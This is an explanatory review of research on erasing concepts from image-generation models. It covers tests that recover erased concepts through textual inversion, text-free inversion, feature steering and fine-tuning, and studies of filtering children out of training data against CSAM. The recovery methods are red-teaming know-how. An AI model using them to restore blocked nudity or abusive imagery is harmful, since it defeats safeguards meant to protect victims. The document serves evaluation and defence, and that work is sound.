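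One test isn't enough to show that a concept is gone. Against RECE, an automated search for adversarial prompts succeeded only 7.2% of the time, but textual inversion succeeded 58.2% of the time. Results can also differ considerably on the same test. Pham and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both used ESD-u to erase objects, but Pham and colleagues recovered 60.1%, about twice as much as Lu and colleagues. The two groups trained the edits and the vectors differently and used slightly different sets of objects.

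In the test with half-finished images, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model runs the rest. This gives the edited model a rough composition but no learned vector. The model edited with STEREO produced the erased object in 3.2% of images after 5 original-model steps and in 21.2% after 10. Some of that may come from the original model's steps rather than from anything STEREO left behind. But those steps can't be enough by themselves, because a model edited with gradient ascent produced a recognisable object in only 3.2% of images started the same way.

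The noise test adds extra randomness after each step, makes 24 attempts per prompt, and uses CLIP to pick the closest match. It needs neither training nor example images. In a separate comparison, just replacing the usual deterministic sampler with a standard random one brought the erased object back in 20.4% of ESD-x's images, up from almost none. A developer who tests with only one sampler could easily miss that the object can return.

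Lu and colleagues also masked the centre of a picture of the object and had the edited model fill it in. Across the methods, the classifier recognised the object in 61.7% to 69.1% of images, but this is weak evidence that erasure failed, because the classifier scored the whole image and about four-fifths of it was the untouched source picture. CLIP scores for the masked part alone are more informative. They were 29.5 for the original model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for the task-vector method and 22.7 for STEREO. The task-vector model, which had mostly resisted textual inversion, filled in recognisable pieces of *Starry Night*.

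In the final version of their study, Lu and colleagues add a test in which a small classifier, trained to recognise the concept in noisy latents, steers each sampling step towards it. They report traces of concepts even in models that had resisted other tests. But the classifier brings its own knowledge of the concept, so, as with a learned vector, the traces may not come from the model itself. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. The evidence for this is strong for ESD and UCE, because the original prompt brought the concept back once the sampling or the starting image changed, but STEREO is harder to classify.

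### Recovery without text

In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test for an erased concept without describing it in a prompt. With a deterministic sampler, each starting noise leads to exactly one image, so they can work backwards from a picture of a church to a noise that would produce it. They do this with an empty prompt, run the edited model forwards from that noise, and check whether a classifier labels the result a church.

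| | ESD: best of five prompt-based tests | ESD: TINA+ | STEREO: best of five prompt-based tests | STEREO: TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 66% | 90% | 10% | 78% |
| Garbage truck | 32% | 74% | 6% | 66% |
| Parachute | 58% | 84% | 6% | 80% |
| Tench (a fish) | 46% | 64% | 2% | 66% |
| Van Gogh's style | 32% | 60% | 0% | 46% |

STEREO had held up against almost every text-based test, but in this one it did about as badly as ESD on tench and not much better than ESD on the other objects. Xiang and colleagues infer that erasure methods cut the link between words and images but leave the model's visual knowledge in place.

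The test can give a false positive if the starting noise already encodes the picture. An earlier version had this problem. When run on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing, it "recovered" Van Gogh's style in 60% of cases and a celebrity's face in 88%.

The correction uses a property of diffusion. Let S be the sum of the squared values in the clean latent and D the number of values. As noise is added, the expected sum becomes

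a × S + (1 − a) × D

where a falls from 1 to nearly 0. Since D is normally larger than S, the sum should rise. On the random network it fell instead. TINA+ penalises any path whose sum drops far below the expected value, and with this penalty the false recoveries fell to 0% for both.

However, a random network is a poor substitute for a model trained without pictures of churches. Such a model would still have learned walls, windows and sky, and might be able to combine them into a church. The 78% for STEREO therefore shows that the model can still produce particular pictures of churches, but it is less certain that the model has kept a general concept of a church.

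A later result from the same team makes the test more convincing because it shows that a model can fail to reproduce Van Gogh's style in this test and still generate good images. In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pair each Van Gogh-style image with a realistic version of the same scene and train the model to turn the noisy painting into the realistic version, with and without a prompt. The resulting model scored 0% on seven recovery tests, including TINA+ and textual inversion, and its FID was 14.7, compared with 14.0 for the original model.

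That is the best result so far for a single style, but it comes from the group that designed the hardest of the seven tests. The sample may also be small. TINA+ used 50 Van Gogh targets, and a score of 0 out of 50 could still mean a true rate of up to about 6%.

Xiang and colleagues also ran all seven tests on the unedited model, which provides a baseline for the scores. Two of the prompt-based tests produced Van Gogh's style only 40% of the time on that model, so a low score on them is weak evidence that the style has been erased. TINA+ reached 76% on the unedited model and between 60% and 74% on seven of the eight earlier erasure methods, so by this measure most of those methods had removed very little of the style.

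### Switching internal features back on

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) train a sparse autoencoder, which represents the network's internal activity as a long list of features with only a few active at a time. Using pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "cat" and "dog", they find features that respond to cats in the original model and respond less after erasure. They then add 30 of these features back inside the network while the edited model generates from an ordinary prompt. As a control, they add 30 random features at the same strengths.

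The team tested six erasure methods on 13 concepts and could audit 67 of the 78 combinations. They counted 40 of these as recovered because the chosen features beat the random ones by at least 20 percentage points and passed a significance test. Objects were recovered in 21 of 23 combinations, but art styles in only 5 of 19. With UCE, the chosen features brought cats back in 76% of images, and random features in none.

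The count of 40 is generous because it includes combinations that passed under either of two rules for choosing where to intervene. Under the separate rules, 22 and 37 passed. Some design choices also drew on earlier test results. When the researchers fixed everything in advance and ran a new test on cats and UCE, the chosen features succeeded in 7 of 48 images and the random ones in none, which fell short of the researchers' own threshold. Some of the images counted as recovered showed cat fur but no cat.

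The low rate for styles doesn't show that the styles are gone. A different intervention, which added the average difference between the two prompts' activity, brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh and Monet where the selected features had mostly failed. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that even a success doesn't show how much the edited model kept, because the features' values come from the original model. Their method can make the concept appear when the prompt doesn't mention it, so the added features clearly supply some of the content.

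### Damage to other abilities

A model that could no longer draw anything would pass every recovery test, so the scores mean little without a measure of what else the edit changed. Lu and colleagues measured this using ten images of each of the other concepts in their set. The test was small, but it showed large losses with gradient ascent, task vectors and STEREO.

As with UCE, general quality scores can fail to reflect such losses. In the VisualErase comparison, a STEREO model with Van Gogh's style erased had an FID of 15.8, against 14.0 for the original, and a CLIP score of 26.0, against 26.6 (higher is better). Those scores suggest only slight damage, but Lu and colleagues' STEREO models, which covered many more erased concepts, lost about a third of their accuracy on unrelated objects. One score can also improve while the other worsens. MACE, a method designed to erase many concepts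 at once, improved FID to 12.4 but lowered the CLIP score to 23.5.

Sometimes it isn't obvious what counts as damage. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also remove the related style of Edvard Munch. A developer worried about imitation might accept that loss, while a user who wants a Munch would call it a fault. Evaluators have to decide this before testing, because an image of a Munch-like sky could show either that erasure failed or that the model successfully preserved other styles.

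### A test protocol

For a developer who has the original and edited weights, the evidence supports roughly the following procedure:

1. **Define the boundary.** List the names, paraphrases and examples that should disappear, and the close relatives that should remain.
2. **Test the original model first.** Every recovery test needs a score on the unedited model. Check a sample of the classifier's decisions by eye, since detectors can reward a texture or a fragment.
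3. **Try ordinary use.** Include prompts that imply the concept without naming it, and use many random seeds with both a deterministic and a random sampler.
4. **Try several kinds of recovery.** Run textual inversion, have the edited model finish images begun by the original, and add a test without text such as TINA+. Adversarial prompts alone would have made RECE look much safer than it is.
5. **Run a control for each test.** Apply textual inversion to a concept that was scarce in training, text-free inversion to an untrained network, and feature tests to random features. If the control also "recovers" the concept, the test is supplying it.
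6. **Measure the damage on specific things.** Test close relatives, unrelated objects and combinations such as a colour with an object, alongside FID and CLIP.
7. **Report the worst results as well as the averages.** Give them for each concept and each test, with the number of images. If nothing brings the concept back, the accurate claim is that these tests did not recover it.

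## Deciding whether erasure is enough to release a model's weights

The recovery tests above don't change the edited model's weights. A company that serves images from its own machines can enforce that condition. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further and leave out SLD and the output filter. The company also can't correct a mistake, because nobody can roll back every downloaded copy, as the International AI Safety Report points out (quoted in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025).

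Erasure also protects little if the unerased original is public. An ESD version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 suits people who would rather not see nudity, but anyone who wants it can download the ordinary version. For a release decision, studies of erasure in Stable Diffusion 1.4 are mainly useful as a guide to what a developer could do with a new model whose unerased weights are never released.

### Restoring a concept on purpose

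The first version of *Erased or Dormant?* gives detailed figures for ESD and UCE. The researchers took models with one of the usual ten object classes erased and lightly fine-tuned them in two ways. The first reverses ESD's training target, so that the prediction for the concept's name moves towards the concept. The second is DreamBooth, a standard way of teaching an image model a particular subject from a few pictures. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased object.

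| | Original model | After erasure | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

In a timing test on one object, both kinds took less than seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

The 76.7% should be read with caution because the edited model presumably relearned churches from targets computed with the original model, which never lost the concept. The reversed target adds the difference between the prediction for the concept's name and the unconditional prediction. In a model edited with ESD, that difference points away from the concept, so adding it would only deepen the erasure. A developer can prevent this kind of relearning by keeping the original model private.

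DreamBooth doesn't need the original, but it is designed to teach models things they don't know, so its success is poor evidence that ESD left the concept in the weights. It also didn't always help recover the concept. UCE had left golf balls recognisable in 68.5% of images, and DreamBooth reduced that to 15%.

Whether the knowledge was dormant or new matters much more to a researcher studying erasure than to a developer about to publish weights. The developer mostly needs to know how easily someone can get the concept back, which for ordinary objects takes a few pictures and a few minutes.

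### Concepts that return by accident

People also fine-tune downloaded models for harmless reasons, such as improving portraits. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested whether this can accidentally undo an erasure. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, then fine-tuned the models on random images from the same domain, leaving out the erased concepts. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities from a model, they fine-tuned it on pictures of other celebrities.

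Of the four methods new to this report, SDD and EraseDiff train the model to stop responding to the concept's name, as ESD does. SalUn and SHS find the weights that matter most for the concept, then retrain those. The table gives the percentage of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images that show the erased content before and after the harmless fine-tuning. The last column covers violence, hate, harassment and self-harm, using I2P prompts with at least a 70% chance of producing an inappropriate image.

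| | 100 celebrities | Three objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0.0 → 35.5 | – |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

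The fine-tuning images show other celebrities, so they are more closely related to the erased celebrity than Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest when they call them "seemingly unrelated". The test is still realistic, because people do fine-tune models on faces.

UCE is the most stable method under harmless fine-tuning, and its results for names and objects are impressive. For unsafe content, it had erased so little that not much could come back. The DreamBooth figures show that its stability does not extend to fine-tuning on pictures of the erased concept. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that UCE is stable because its edit maps the concept's name directly to something more general, such as "a person", and changes only the cross-attention layers. Fully fine-tuning those layers brought back only a little of what had been erased.

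After MACE had erased ten celebrities from a model, just 20 fine-tuning steps were enough for it to generate some of them again. With ESD, concepts came back more strongly when more of them had been erased. Some models also generated an erased object when the prompt asked for something else, so a prompt for an airplane could produce a car.

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, likewise found that erased concepts return after fine-tuning, even with general or unrelated prompts. They screened their fine-tuning images with a classifier, so stray examples of the concept are less likely to have caused the return.

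To explain the effect, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a simplified, linear diffusion model. They show that fine-tuning pushes the weights back into the erased directions with a strength of at least

2 × √(1 − α) × √γ

where α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise grows, and γ measures how far the fine-tuning directions overlap with the erased ones. They conclude that any overlap makes some return inevitable. The bound doesn't quite establish that. It defines γ as the smallest overlap of any fine-tuning direction, so γ drops to zero, and the guarantee with it, as soon as one direction has nothing to do with the erased concept. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

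### Erasure that anticipates fine-tuning

*Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ResAlign, which is meant to keep harmful behaviour from returning when a model is fine-tuned after erasure. During erasure, it estimates what later fine-tuning would do to the weights and adjusts them so that less of that behaviour comes back.

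Simulating every step of that later training would take a great deal of compute. ResAlign instead treats the fine-tuned weights as the solution to a single problem, which is to fit the new data while staying close to the starting weights (a construction called a Moreau envelope). It can then estimate, with little compute, how changing the starting weights would change the result. It also varies the simulated fine-tuning so that the protection doesn't depend on one dataset or training method.

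Li and colleagues report that ResAlign consistently retains safety better than earlier methods across a range of datasets and fine-tuning techniques, while the model still generates harmless images well. That makes it a reasonable choice for a developer worried that I2P-style content will return when customers fine-tune on something harmless, such as pictures of pets. But the earlier methods mostly failed, so outperforming them doesn't establish a minimum effort needed to bring the content back. Better resistance to accidental recovery also doesn't guarantee better resistance to someone who collects examples of the forbidden content and keeps training until it appears.

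### Leaving the concept out of the training data

If further training can restore an erased concept, a developer might prefer that the model never learn it. Safe Latent Diffusion objects that steering needs the model's own knowledge of what to avoid, but this carries little weight when users can run the model without the steering.

The gravest use of these models is making child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Removing known CSAM from the training data isn't enough to prevent this, because a model trained on separate images of children and adult sexual content may be able to combine them. Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and All Tech Is Human therefore recommend, among other measures, removing images of children from datasets that include adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

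Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses*, tested whether such filtering works. Generating CSAM would have been illegal and unethical, so they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. The glasses take the place of the sexual content, as a concept that the model has learned separately and has to combine with the concept of a child.

They began by comparing more than 20 automated ways of detecting children in captioned images. The best method found 93.9% of the images with children in one dataset, but also flagged 35% of those without. It was too expensive to use on the second, larger dataset, so they used another method there, which found 87.3%. They estimated that about 9,800 images of children remained in the first dataset and 519,000 in the second.

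The team then trained Stable Diffusion models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data and asked paid raters whether the images showed a child wearing glasses. If each image succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Creţu and colleagues report the smallest number of attempts that gives a 95% chance of at least one success. With ordinary prompts, the filtered models needed 12 attempts on the smaller dataset, which corresponds to success on about 22% to 24% of images, and 9 on the larger. An automated search for better prompts reduced the numbers to 9 and 7. Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, an account from the lead researcher's institute, puts the extra effort at up to about 10 prompts.

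Light fine-tuning on ordinary pictures of children removed most of the small benefit of filtering. The filtered model then needed one more attempt than the unfiltered model on the smaller dataset and no extra attempts on the larger one. Filtering also made no significant difference when the researchers personalised the models to a particular child.

However, the number of attempts understates the effect of filtering. With ordinary prompts, raters judged the children in the filtered models' images to be about seven years older on average than those in the unfiltered models' images. Fine-tuning reduced the gap to about three years. The filtered models could still pass the test, but they had evidently learned a good deal less about young children than the unfiltered models had.

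A better detector might leave fewer images behind, so the team also simulated a perfect filter by testing Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. No prompt produced the character at first, but after they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures, 87 of 100 images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. The name contains the Spanish word for kitten, so they repeated the test with its letters scrambled. When they fine-tuned the text encoder too, the result was 85 of 100.

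Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filtering offers limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight models. Their evidence comes close to supporting this for anyone willing to fine-tune, but "none" is too strong a conclusion to draw from experiments that used glasses as a stand-in. Glasses are a common accessory that appears on all sorts of faces in the training data, and the researchers acknowledge that CSAM is more complex and that a model's abilities may differ for the two. The main experiments also filtered out only children. If a developer removed adult sexual content as well, fine-tuning would have to restore more, and how much more effort that would take is an open question. The Sprigatito experiment doesn't settle it, since a cartoon cat is a small addition for a model that can already generate cats and cartoons.

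Filtering also has side effects. On the larger dataset, which contains only images with faces, the filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures with a face in them show children. Prompts for "mother" produced older women. Removing every person from the data would be more thorough. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model that could not draw people at all after such filtering, but few users would want a model with that limitation.

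### Why filtering lasts longer in language models

O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on such text, more than ten times as much as models protected after training.

The difference is probably due partly to what the models have to relearn. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge from a small share of the training documents, and less well for general tendencies such as toxicity. A virologist's laboratory technique is precise knowledge of this kind, but the appearance of a child fits that description badly, because a model trained on adults can already generate faces, bodies, skin and clothes, and needs only to adjust them.

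The retraining material also differs in cost. Creating the biology dataset and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000, whereas pictures of everyday subjects are free and plentiful. The two studies also use different tests. The language models had to answer a whole set of questions correctly, but an image model fails if one picture in a dozen shows the erased concept.

The language models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and none of the defences tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. For image models, the effect of filtering is likely to last longest when the missing content is specialised, hard to collect and unlike anything else the model can draw. Nudity, celebrities and famous art styles meet none of these conditions.

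### What a developer can find out before release

Black Forest Labs, which develops FLUX, combined both approaches in FLUX.2, filtering the training data and suppressing concepts in the model. In February 2026 it reported 77% to 98% fewer vulnerabilities than in earlier checkpoints, based on about 3,800 prompts run by a firm it had hired. Publishing results from an outside tester is better than simply asserting that a model is safe. But the percentages don't show how many vulnerabilities remain, and the company did not test resistance to fine-tuning, which is where the erased models in the studies above failed.

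That omission matters because people who make abusive images do alter models. Creţu and colleagues chose the Stable Diffusion 1.x design for their experiments because reports on AI-generated CSAM describe it as popular with offenders. The reports say fine-tuning and personalisation are also popular with offenders, and that tutorials and online services reduce the skill required. The older models will stay in circulation whatever a developer does with a new one, but the developer can control whether the new model makes abusive images easier to produce, more realistic or closer in likeness to a real victim.

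Personalisation also limits what erasing names can do against non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Erasing 100 celebrities may hinder fakes of those 100, but most victims are private individuals whom the model could never draw from a name. Someone who adds a private person's face to the model doesn't have to recover anything the developer erased. Erasing the ability to draw realistic nudity matters more against NCII than erasing names.

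A developer can assess the risk that a model will produce CSAM without generating any. It can start by hand-labelling a sample of the training data to estimate how many images of children and how much sexual content the filters missed. It can then use harmless combinations, such as a child wearing glasses, to test how readily the model combines concepts it learned separately, both as released and after fine-tuning. It should run the same tests on an unfiltered or unerased model for comparison. It should test adult nudity and ordinary pictures of clothed children separately and never combine the two.

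None of these tests directly measures whether a model can produce illegal images. The glasses test covers only images with visible faces, so a good score would not rule out other kinds of abusive image. A bad score is more informative, because if a model easily recombines harmless concepts, there is little reason to expect it to fail on harmful ones. Koltermann reports that Creţu calls for better stand-ins, for tests against realistic adversaries, and for companies to publish their safety tests, noting that many support the child-safety recommendations without saying which measures they have adopted. For an open-weight model, tests against realistic adversaries have to include people who change the weights.

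Before publishing the weights, a developer should be able to answer these questions:

- Is an unerased version of this model, or an equally capable one, already public? If so, what does this release add for someone who wants to misuse it?
- Who is the erasure meant to stop? Protecting users from unwanted nudity is a much easier task than stopping a person who is trying to produce it.
- Does the concept return after the kinds of harmless fine-tuning that customers are likely to do?
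- How much time, data and money does it take to restore a harmless stand-in deliberately, and how does that compare with teaching the same thing to a model that never knew it?
- For CSAM, has the model learned both ingredients? If it has, what justifies releasing it with both?
- Did anyone outside the company run the tests, with permission to change the weights, and will the company publish the failures?
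- Would the release still be acceptable if someone restored the concept the next day and shared the result? If it wouldn't, the developer should keep the weights private, since it can't take them back.
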